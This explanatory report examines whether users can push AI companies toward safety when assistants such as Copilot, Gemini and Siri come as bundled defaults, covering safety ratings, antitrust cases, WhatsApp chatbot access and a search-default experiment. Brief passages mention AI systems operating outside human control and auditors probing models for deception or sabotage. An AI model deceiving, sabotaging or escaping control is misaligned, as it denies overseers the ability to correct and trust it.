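# Can users reward safer AI models when assistants arrive as defaults?

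## What it takes for users to reward a safer assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Siri and Microsoft's Copilot are products that people talk to, by typing or aloud, to get answers or hand over tasks. The answers come from an underlying AI system called a model, and one assistant may use several models from different companies. Many people use an assistant they never picked, because it came with their phone, operating system or office software. In most markets, customers give companies some reason to make safe products, because people who know of a danger refuse to buy or pay less. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that the literature on product safety generally accepts this. It is much less clear whether this also holds for a product that people didn't ask for.

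Suppose an accountant's employer subscribes to Microsoft 365. Microsoft offers Copilot Chat to people who sign in under a qualifying business subscription, so she has an AI assistant she didn't ask for. In July 2026 she reads that Anthropic, which makes Claude, came first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts give AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. She wonders whether she should use Claude.

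Copilot is her default, the option a person gets without choosing anything. It is also part of a bundle, a set of products supplied or priced together. Defaults and bundles often occur together, but an office package may include an assistant that users don't see unless they look for it, which makes it bundled but barely a default. Hunt, Luca and Petrie explain in their work on browsers that a phone's operating system can come with an app already installed and set as the default, and that many people then use it without ever making a choice.

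### Five conditions

A user's interest in Claude puts pressure on an AI company only if she can switch assistants, can tell which one is safer, and cares enough to switch. The company must also lose something when she leaves and respond by making its models safer.

The list adapts the "action cycle" that Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) described in *Targeting Transparency*, which looked at laws that make companies publish information, such as calorie counts on American menus. Consumers have to see the information, understand it and use it when they choose. Companies then have to notice the changed choices and respond in a way that reduces the risk. They warn that many disclosure policies fail at one of these steps.

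The accountant can open Claude in a browser tab and use it alongside Copilot Chat, which economists call multi-homing, although her employer may well forbid this if the work involves clients' accounts. The two assistants would not compete on equal terms. If an administrator assigns her a paid add-on licence, Copilot can draw on her meetings, emails, chats and files. Without the licence, it works from the web and from files she uploads. Administrators can also allow or block its web search. According to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*, people without the paid licence lose Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote from 15 April 2026. Only licence holders get the full version in those apps, which includes a choice of model. So someone in IT or purchasing decides which assistant is most closely integrated with her spreadsheets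 and whether she can choose its model.

Nobody showed this user a choice screen, which asks people to pick a provider from a list instead of giving them a default. She may have even less choice on a phone. Scott Morton (2026) points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that people generally carry one device. An assistant that works badly on that device can therefore hardly reach the device's owner.

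Telling which assistant is safer is harder than the news story made it sound. The institute's reviewers graded nine companies, not their products, and Microsoft was not among them. They used 37 indicators covering matters such as governance and risk assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a small gap at the top, with a C+ for Anthropic and a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft, which had run its office Copilot entirely on OpenAI's models, turned to Anthropic's Claude for spreadsheets and presentations because Claude handled them better. A user who left Copilot over safety could therefore end up with a model from a company that already supplies Copilot. An assistant may be a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge reliably even after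 using it.

Even if she knows the answer, she has to care enough to act on it. A somewhat lower chance of harm has to outweigh whatever Copilot does better, plus the switching cost, which is the time, effort, money or data she would lose by changing provider. She pays nothing herself for Copilot Chat but might have to pay for a Claude subscription. Someone can also understand a safety grade and agree with it, yet not switch because they have urgent work to finish.

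If a worker switches from Microsoft's bundled Copilot to another assistant, her employer keeps paying for the subscription because it needs Word and Excel. Microsoft loses some usage and perhaps a later sale of the paid add-on, but it saves the computing her questions used. That is a much smaller loss than the monthly fee OpenAI loses when a ChatGPT subscriber cancels. If she keeps both assistants and uses Copilot less, Microsoft may not count her as a lost customer at all.

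The accountant has the least control over how the company responds. Its managers have to notice that people are leaving, work out that safety is the reason, and decide that a safer model is the best remedy. A price cut or a new feature might win the same people back for less. Weil and colleagues also warn that companies may raise a published measure without improving what it is meant to track, as in greenwashing. In the accountant's case, the response may also depend on a second company, because Microsoft sells the assistant but another company may have trained the model. However, managers sometimes act on a disclosure before the public has reacted, so a rating can influence them simply because they fear losing customers.

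Since all five conditions have to hold together, few users may meet all of them even if a moderate share meets each one. If half of 1,000 such workers are free to change, a fifth of those can tell which assistant is safer, and a tenth of those care enough to move, ten people leave. These figures are invented, and the real shares would not be independent, since people who care about safety are the most likely to read up on it. But the example shows why many concerned users may create little commercial pressure, and why one employer that moves its whole staff could matter more than those ten people.

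### Safety for the user and safety for others

"Safer" has so far covered two things. An assistant can harm the person who uses it, through bad advice, leaked data or emotional dependence. It can also harm people who have never used it, as when a criminal uses it to write scams or break into a computer network. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys risks of both kinds, from misleading advice and companion apps, which simulate personal relationships, to cyberattacks and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Buyers have a private reason to pay only for protection from harm that would fall on them.

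Sometimes the same safety feature protects both the buyer and other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt people in the car, pedestrians and other drivers. Car buyers want working brakes for their own safety, and those brakes also protect pedestrians. Many AI harms have no such overlap. When somebody uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image, an example from Bengio and colleagues, the victim is harmed and the user gets what he asked for. That user would, if anything, pay for weaker safeguards. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and a company has little commercial reason to spend money preventing it.

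The accountant's private interest is in keeping clients' figures confidential and getting the tax rules right. The index that caught her eye largely covers other things, such as existential safety, one of its six domains, which is roughly whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very powerful AI under control. She has a stake in that, as everyone does, but her switching assistants would barely change the danger. She might still switch out of conscience, as some shoppers pay extra for fair-trade coffee, but conscience alone would have to outweigh the whole burden of switching.

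Some safety work serves both groups. Kahn reported that many business customers find Claude harder to push past its guardrails, whether the result would be instructions for a bioweapon, a leaked company secret or hate speech. A bank that pays for a model that protects its secrets may therefore also get one that resists bioweapon requests. But there is no reason to expect this added protection to cover every danger. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) illustrates the business customer's motive with a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will train a safer model itself or pay its supplier to do so. The paper covers only lower-impact errors like this one, not catastrophic risks.

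### Where opinions divide

Anthropic's leaders are the best-known optimists about market pressure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in Time's *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety, in which a careful developer's commercial success forces its rivals to be careful too. Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability", and a manager at the business software company Salesforce said its customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that a reputation for safe development probably attracts talent as well as customers.

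Rinehart (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*. He argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. He points to automated auditors, AI systems that put another model through realistic conversations to draw out deception or sabotage. His argument is about developers, and could hold even if no user ever compared two safety grades. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches public policy in Chicago, expects competition to have the opposite effect. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, she argues that when being first brings enormous rewards, each additional competitor gives every firm more reason to cut corners.

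Others doubt that users' preferences reach the developer at all. Scott Morton worries that a company that controls the phone can favour its own assistant, however good the others are. In *Old habits die hard*, Mozilla makes a similar complaint about Microsoft, whose Edge browser competes with Mozilla's Firefox. It describes a Windows search bar that opens Edge even when the user has made another browser the default, and accuses Microsoft of continuing such practices in AI. Neither is writing about model safety, but if defaults prevent a better product from winning, a product that is better only in being safer has no obvious way to win either.

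Some of the same people think regulators can fix this. Scott Morton supports the European Commission's draft measures of April 2026, which would make Google open Android to rival assistants on the same terms as its own. In Britain, the competition regulator, the CMA, proposed in January 2026 that Google show people a choice screen for search engines at first use and regularly afterwards, and make it easier to switch in between. A choice screen would let people choose an assistant, but they would also need a trustworthy label to know which one is safer. Weil and colleagues cite five-star car safety ratings and restaurant hygiene grades as formats that make complex information usable. But they say policymakers should look for another tool where there is no consensus on how to measure the risk, and there may not yet be one for AI.

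Sceptics who doubt that users will reward safety want to rely on law or liability instead. Even Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the grades, told Fortune (2025) that without regulation the race between AI companies trumps safety precautions. The institute's reviewers have since reported that the four highest-ranked companies in its 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. If a court can make a company pay for harm to people outside the transaction, the company has a reason to prevent that harm even if its customers don't care about it. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition, where safeguards against misuse cost money that companies may not recover without liability or rules. Bengio and colleagues explain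 that liability is hard to apply to AI because harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

Other writers fall between these camps and want a legal minimum with competition on top. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that companies fix unreliable models quickly when customers are angry, but notes that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. It concludes that a race to the top also needs minimum standards that rise over time. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes enforceable standards, ongoing oversight and a market that rewards firms for exceeding the standards. Under that plan, regulators would deal with the worst practices, and users would only have to reward what a company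 does beyond the minimum, though they would still need to be able to see it.

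## How assistants are bundled and how far that decides what people use

The accountant got Copilot through her employer's subscription. Companies also bundle assistants with phones, laptops and messaging apps, and the method of bundling determines what a dissatisfied user can do. Refusing to pay for an assistant costs its maker more than deleting it does, but a user can refuse only if the assistant is priced separately.

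### The forms of bundling

The simplest form of bundling is preinstallation. Siri comes on every iPhone, Gemini on most new Android phones and the Copilot app on Windows 11. Windows 11 had 1 billion users by January 2026, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Preinstallation alone is a modest advantage, because a rival's app takes a minute to install and usually has a free version. It matters most for people who would never have looked for an assistant.

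A reserved button or wake word is harder for a rival to match. Holding the side button on an iPhone opens Siri, and holding the power button on many Android phones opens Gemini. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* recounts that new laptops have a Copilot key. A wake word, such as "Hey Google", lets the owner call up the assistant without touching the phone. Someone who prefers Claude may have to unlock the phone, find the icon and tap the microphone. That takes a few seconds every time, and not many people will bother for a quick question such as how long to boil an egg.

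Assistants also differ in what they can access. To explain a letter that is open on the screen, an assistant needs permission to read the screen, and to reply it needs permission to operate the email app. The company that makes the operating system controls both permissions and can give its own assistant more access than others. Office assistants similarly need access to files, calendars and messages, and Microsoft allows rivals some of this access. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which carries out multi-step office tasks, can reach Microsoft 365 through a connector. In June 2026, Microsoft used that connector to compare Claude Cowork with its own Copilot Cowork, and Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* reports that Copilot Cowork was 30% to 40% cheaper to run. So a rival can get access to the files and still be at a disadvantage on price.

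A subscription can also include the assistant in its price. In January 2025, Google stopped selling Gemini as an add-on to Workspace, its package of Gmail, Docs and other office tools. It included Gemini in the business plans and raised their price. Microsoft did much the same with the home versions of Microsoft 365. Subscribers then pay the same whether or not they use the assistant, so a rival that charges $20 a month has to compete with one that costs them nothing extra.

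In workplaces, including the accountant's, an administrator switches the assistant on. Product Impact Pod's *Microsoft's Copilot Problem Isn't Adoption. It's Coerced Adoption* calls it "coerced adoption" when an assistant's buyer and its user want different things. The purchasing department wants to meet its compliance rules and deal with few suppliers, while the employee wants help with a particular job.

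The main products combine these forms differently and give users different ways to opt out. Phone and app makers change these settings often, so the entries for Siri and Meta AI describe them as of late 2025.

| Assistant | Can the user remove it? | Can the user replace it? | Can the user decline to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Windows | Home users can uninstall the app | Yes, with any rival app or website | It has no separate charge |
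| Copilot in Microsoft 365 for home | A setting turns it off | Yes, but a rival works outside Word and Excel or through an add-in | Only by moving to a plan without Copilot, if Microsoft offers one |
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 for business | Users can hide the floating button; administrators control the rest | If the employer allows it | The employer can refuse the paid add-on; Copilot Chat costs nothing extra |
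| Gemini on Android | Users can turn it off | Yes, another app can become the default assistant | The basic version has no separate charge |
| Gemini in Workspace | Administrators can turn it off | If the employer allows it | No, the plan's price includes it |
| Siri | Users can turn it off but not delete it | Rival apps work, but outside Japan they cannot take over the side button | It has no separate charge |
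| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Users can delete the chat but not the button | Through separate apps, and inside WhatsApp where Meta allows it | It has no separate charge |

Few people in the table can withhold money. Home subscribers to Microsoft 365 sometimes can, and that has led to a court case.

### Declining to pay for Copilot in Australia

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024. The annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft told subscribers on automatic renewal about the change in two emails and a blog post. According to the Australian competition and consumer regulator, Microsoft gave them two options in these messages, to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

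Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan that kept the old features at the old price, without Copilot, but subscribers saw it only if they clicked "Cancel subscription" and went on to the next page. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, sued in October 2025. According to its *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, about 2.7 million customers were affected, and many would have chosen Classic if they had known about it.

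If all 2.7 million paid the increase, Microsoft would collect between A$108 million and A$135 million more each year. Each subscriber who found the Classic plan and switched to it would reduce that by A$40 or A$50. That is a much clearer loss to Microsoft than when the accountant opens Claude in another tab. But Microsoft could not learn much about safety from it, because subscribers who dislike the price, dislike AI in general or distrust this particular model would all click the same button.

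After the regulator sued, Microsoft wrote to customers offering a switch to Classic with a refund (iTnews, *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). It is still fighting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out the defence. Microsoft admits that the emails and the original blog post did not mention Classic, but points to a January 2025 blog post that did. It argues that new features are the essence of a software subscription, and that Classic was a "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, a plan that would get no further AI features and would eventually end.

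Lawyers at Maddocks doubt that this will succeed, because a message that lists a customer's choices but omits the cheapest can be a misleading half-truth. The Federal Court had not ruled when they wrote in July 2026. The same month, Britain's CMA opened a similar investigation into whether Microsoft had obscured the Classic plan there (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

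Since January 2025, subscribers have also been able to turn Copilot off with a setting, but Microsoft still charges them the same price.

### Google's deals with phone makers

On phones, the company that makes a product pays for it to be the default. Google pays phone makers and browser companies to give its search engine the best position, and a US court has ruled on how far it may do the same for Gemini. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally monopolised online search, and in September 2025 he ordered remedies that also cover AI, to keep Google from securing that market with the same contracts.

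The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* lists the main limits on Google. The company may not make exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It also may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to license another Google app, or make payment for one app depend on the placement of another. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that the final ruling in December 2025 requires Google to renegotiate any default deal for its search engine or AI app every year. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* adds that partners can choose separately for each device and each access point on it, including voice assistants and AI apps. Samsung could therefore keep Gemini on one phone and put a rival on another.

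Google can still pay for the position. In a later court filing, the US Department of Justice notes that the judge rejected both compulsory choice screens and a complete ban on payments. A rival can now bid each year, but it has to bid against Google. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) cites an estimate that Google pays Apple $20 billion a year for its position in search. A small developer whose only advantage is an excellent safety record seems unlikely to outbid Google.

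Google filed notice of appeal in January 2026 and asked the appeals court in May to overturn the whole judgment, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). In August, campaigners asked the same court to strengthen the remedy. American Antitrust Institute's *AAI urges DC Circuit to affirm Google's liability but strengthen remedy* (2026) objects that the judge left payments for defaults in place after condemning them as part of the monopoly.

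### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia inside the app. These assistants used the WhatsApp Business API, which lets companies connect their systems to WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from the API, and from 15 January only Meta AI remained.

Competition authorities moved unusually fast. Italy imposed temporary measures in December 2025, before the ban took effect. The country has 37 million WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. In Brazil, two small assistants, Luzia and Zapia, asked the competition authority, CADE, to step in, and it suspended the new terms in January 2026. According to CADE, Meta argued on appeal that chatbots could overload the app's infrastructure.

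Meta then replaced the ban with a charge. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update* (2026) gives the Brazilian rate as $0.0625 for each message the chatbot sends. For a user who gets ten replies a day, the assistant's maker would owe Meta almost $19 a month, about the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription. A company could not keep offering a free assistant on those terms. CADE (2026) upheld a fine against Meta and WhatsApp in April 2026 and decided that chatbots could operate without the extra charge.

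The European Union reached a similar position in June. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) says the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban and gives Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. The temporary order is based on what the Commission calls an infringement "at first sight". It lasts until the ongoing full investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to the competition commissioner's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026).

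*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's complaint that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use for free a service that other European businesses pay for. That objection has some force for OpenAI but much less for Luzia. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May (2026), say Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August.

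According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta told the Commission that rivals did not need WhatsApp, and the Commission rejected this argument. Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp did not stop anyone from opening ChatGPT's own app. It most harmed small assistants that people knew only from WhatsApp, and whose users might not have followed them elsewhere.

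### Copilot's seats and Copilot's users

Microsoft is a good test of what bundling achieves, because it put Copilot almost everywhere and publishes some of the results. In January 2026 it had 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, or 3.3% of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats. By July it had passed 30 million, which is still only about 7% if the total had not changed much.

A paid seat is a licence for the full product, which costs up to $30 per user per month, according to Foley. The number of paid seats leaves out people who use only the free Copilot Chat. Microsoft says only that there were "multiples more" of those users than paid seats in January.

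Microsoft bundled the free assistant, not the paid seat, so the 7% doesn't show that bundling failed. It reflects how many employers would pay for a better assistant when they already had one free. Some of those that declined may have found the free one good enough, which would be a success for the bundle.

Greg DeMichillie, an analyst whom Foley quotes, makes a better comparison, with OpenAI. It claimed roughly 35 million paying users in the summer of 2025, mostly consumers, and had only the product itself to attract them. DeMichillie concludes that Office isn't much of an advantage in getting people to pay for AI. Microsoft's paid seats have doubled since, which weakens his argument somewhat, but large employers account for part of that growth. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats grew more than sevenfold in a year, and purchases like these don't show which assistant individual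 employees prefer.

It is unclear how many of the paid seats are used. Digital Trends reports that surveys put weekly use at 20% to 30% of paid seats, but doesn't name the surveys. Microsoft says that average weekly engagement with Copilot is on a par with Outlook and Teams, which many office workers have open all day, but doesn't define engagement. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and neither is reliable enough to support a conclusion.

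The seat count may also soon become weaker evidence that customers wanted the paid Copilot, if Microsoft sells more of it in packages. Digital Trends describes one such package, Business Standard, which costs $23.50 a month with the paid Copilot and $14 without it.

### Workers who have both Copilot and ChatGPT

Bundling does not seem to fully decide which assistant people use. Product Impact Pod reports that 76% of employees with access to both ChatGPT and Copilot, the assistant inside Word, choose ChatGPT. The figure probably comes from *AI Choice 2026*, a report by the research firm Recon Analytics that the article lists among its sources. But the article does not say how many people answered, when they answered or what they were asked.

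Those details could change the meaning considerably. "Choose" might refer to the tool people use most, the one they like best or the one they would keep if they had to give up the other. The sample could also skew the result towards ChatGPT. Some workers have both tools because they took out a ChatGPT subscription themselves, and they would naturally favour it. Some employers may have bought ChatGPT because their staff disliked Copilot. The 76% suggests that many workers will pass over a bundled assistant for one they prefer, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

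The 76% figure also covers only people who have an alternative. It leaves out workers whose employers provide Copilot and block ChatGPT, although bundling decides their choice most completely. It is uncertain how common this situation is, but many businesses allow several assistants. In Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey of US businesses, 55% had approved or were using Gemini, 48% ChatGPT and 45% Copilot. These shares add up to 148%, so they must overlap considerably. Copilot led among organisations with 1,000 or more employees.

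Surveys of the general public also find that the most bundled assistants are not the most popular. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in February 44% of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. Meta AI's figure is low for an assistant built into some of the world's most popular apps, although some people may use it without thinking of it as a chatbot.

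In the same survey, ChatGPT leads Copilot by 61% to 17% among adults under 30, but by only 19% to 10% among those aged 65 and over. One explanation is that older people are less likely to look for an assistant, so the one already on their computer accounts for more of their use. Pew did not set out to test this, and younger people may instead have jobs or studies that suit ChatGPT better.

Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* reports that about 57% of people who have heard of ChatGPT use it each month. The share is about the same for Gemini, but only 36% for Copilot. Awareness of Copilot rose while active use stayed flat at about 21%, so Microsoft's distribution seems to have made Copilot better known without adding much use. Google also bundles Gemini heavily, so bundling alone cannot explain the gap between Gemini and Copilot. Something about the products,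 or about where people encounter them, must also matter.

Exposure at work may still shape what people use at home. In PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, personal use is higher among people who encountered an assistant at work than among people who did not, by 10 percentage points for Copilot, 9 for Gemini, 4 for ChatGPT and 1 for Meta AI. These gaps don't establish a workplace effect, as PYMNTS claims they do, because people whose employers provide AI tools probably also have different jobs, incomes and levels of interest in technology, any of which could raise their personal use. The difference is also 9 points for Claude and Perplexity, neither of which is part of a major office suite. So the effect, if it is real, may come from using an assistant at work rather than from bundling.

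### Gemini's billion users

Gemini looks like the strongest evidence that bundling shapes what people use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app in October 2025, 750 million in February 2026 and more than 1 billion in October 2026. Over the year to January 2026, Gemini's share of the chatbot app market rose from 14.7% to 25.2% while ChatGPT's fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, according to data from the tracking firm Apptopia reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). The American Economic Liberties Project attributes Gemini's gains to paid placement and argues that Google is repeating in AI the tactic that built its search monopoly.

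But several other things changed at the same time. Google released an image generator that went viral and a much better model, Gemini 3, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called a "positive driver" of growth. The number of people using AI also grew everywhere. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, a stricter count than monthly users, so ChatGPT has kept growing even as its share has fallen.

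In Apptopia's figures, Elon Musk's Grok grew faster than Gemini over the same year. Its share of the app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2%, a gain of almost 14 percentage points, compared with about 10 for Gemini. Grok is part of the social network X, but it doesn't have a phone operating system or office suite behind it, as Gemini does. In December 2025, traffic to Gemini's website rose by 28% while traffic to ChatGPT's fell by almost 6%. People who visit a website have usually decided to go there, unlike people who open Gemini by holding down their phone's power button, although Google can also steer them to the site through its other products.

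Monthly totals don't distinguish people who opened Gemini once by accident from those who rely on it every day, or people who would have downloaded it anyway from those who used it because it was there. They also don't show which assistants Gemini displaced, if any. Apptopia found that one in five AI users has more than one AI app, so a new Gemini user may not have stopped using ChatGPT.

To isolate the effect of bundling, researchers would have to compare similar people who received different defaults. Mehta's ruling may eventually make that possible. If a phone maker gave the assistant button to a rival on one phone and left it with Gemini on another, the difference in assistant use between the two groups of owners would be a reasonable first estimate, as long as the phones attracted similar buyers.

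## Why people stay with a default

Browsers come with Google or Bing already set as the search engine, and economists have run an experiment to find out why so few people change it. The reason also matters for bundled AI assistants. Asking people to choose an assistant could lead many of them to a safer one if they keep the default because they have never thought about the alternatives, but it would change little if they keep it because they like it.

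### Four explanations that look alike

Four office workers might all use the assistant that came with their laptops, each for a different reason. The first would rather use another, but the effort of setting it up and teaching it her preferences is a switching cost that keeps her with the default. The second has never considered an alternative, which is inattention. The third has never tried the rivals and wrongly assumes they are worse. The fourth has tried them all and prefers the default. The company's usage figures don't distinguish between these reasons, so all four are counted as loyal users.

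They would react differently if someone changed their situation.

| Why the person stays | Must choose, with help to switch | Gets paid to try a rival, then must choose | Gets a new default and no further prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | Leaves, if she prefers the rival | Same choice as without the trial | Goes back only if that is worth the effort |
| Inattention | Leaves, if she prefers the rival | Same choice as without the trial | Stays until she happens to think about it, perhaps for good |
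| Mistaken belief about the rival | Stays | May keep the rival, having found it better than expected | May keep the new default for the same reason |
| Real preference for the default | Stays | Takes the money and goes back | Goes back soon |

If hardly anyone switches when made to choose, switching costs and inattention can't be keeping most people with the default. Paying people to try the rival then helps show whether they had misjudged it.

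### The experiment on web search

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried all three interventions on real users in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. In March and April 2024 they recruited Americans with desktop or laptop computers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The main results come from the 1,461 who searched regularly, used one search engine consistently and kept the extension to the end. About 96% of them used Google.

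The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. A control group learned how to change browser bookmarks, a task unrelated to search. The Active Choice group had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help setting it. The Default Change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default and using it for two days, and got no further instructions after that. The Switch Bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make the same choice as the Active Choice group.

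Having to choose made almost no difference to Google users. Only 1.2% of those in the Active Choice group switched to Bing. The group had 149 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a large effect would have been visible. Bing users were more willing to switch, and 14% chose Google when they had to pick. This suggests that more of them had been using a default they didn't want, although only 32 Bing users faced this choice without a trial first.

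Forcing people to choose can have a much larger effect outside technology. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in their online experiment *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed donors, and when people had to choose without a default, 79% said yes. Most people were willing to donate, but many of them did not switch when the default was not to donate. The choice was hypothetical and took one click, but the result still contrasts sharply with search, where very few of the people who stayed with Google as the default already wanted Bing.

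More Google users would choose Bing if they had first tried it. Of those who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks, 33% stayed with it when they had to choose again without pay. People who accept such an offer probably dislike Bing less than those who refuse, so the 33% doesn't apply to Google users in general. But even with the refusers included, Bing's share in the Switch Bonus group was 22% at the end of the study, compared with 2.5% in the Active Choice group. The only difference between the groups was that the Switch Bonus group had been offered money to try Bing.

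In a later survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Getting used to Bing isn't quite the same as correcting a mistaken view of it, but Allcott and colleagues found that their predictions for market shares hardly changed under either interpretation. Bing users who tried Google showed no similar effect, presumably because they already knew Google.

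In the Default Change group, 81% of people accepted the $10 to switch to Bing, and nobody later asked them to choose again. Among those who complied, Bing's share was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people why they still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it.

The experiment also tested whether users leave a product when it gets worse. For half of the people offered $10 to try Bing for two weeks, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, so that the least relevant came first. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall is not statistically significant, though the estimate is consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. If people react this weakly to bad search results, which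 they see every day, they probably won't react strongly to a safety problem they may never see.

### What the model adds

To predict the effect of policies that nobody has tried, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of demand to these results. Its main formula, in simpler notation, gives the share of people who use the alternative to their default:

share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never consider switching. The variable q is how much better people believe the alternative is than the default, and it is negative if they think the alternative is worse. The variable c is the switching cost, spread over the time they expect to keep using the service. Among people who do consider switching, S(q − c) is the share who would switch, given how much their tastes vary. Using the alternative corrects any mistake in q.

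The model's estimate of φ is 34%, so about a third of users never reconsider their search engine. Its estimate of c is less than half a cent per two weeks. The typical user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. This 21-cent difference changes a lot of choices because so many people are close to indifferent between the two search engines.

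The formula also explains why a forced choice changes so little even though a third of users are inattentive. On Chrome, about 2.7% of users would pick Bing if everyone had to choose, given their present beliefs. If 34% of users never consider Bing, its share falls to roughly 1.8%, a loss of less than one percentage point. The loss is larger for a rival that more people want. With correct beliefs, 18% would pick Bing, and the same inattention would cut that to about 12%.

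The table gives the model's predictions for the US desktop market, including browsers that have Bing as their default. The last column shows the estimated gain or loss to users, judged by their own preferences.

| Scenario | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | |
| Everyone makes an active choice, with present beliefs | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows the true quality, but inattention and switching costs remain | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
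| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google gives Bing its search data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Google keeps three-quarters of the market even when every obstacle to switching is removed, so real preference is the largest single explanation for its share, followed by mistaken beliefs. Changing the default moves the most people, but it leaves many inattentive users with a search engine they strongly dislike. The delayed choice screen avoids most of that harm because people try Bing first and then have to choose.

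Some of these figures have changed since an earlier working paper of the same title. In that version, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) reported that 1.1% of Google users and 16% of Bing users switched when they had to choose, and that the typical Chrome user's price for two weeks of Bing was $3.06. Removing all the obstacles raised Bing's share to 26%, compared with 24% in the newer version, and the delayed choice screen reduced Google's share by 16.7 percentage points, compared with about 15. The 33% who stayed with Bing after a paid trial and the 34% who never pay attention are the same in both versions.

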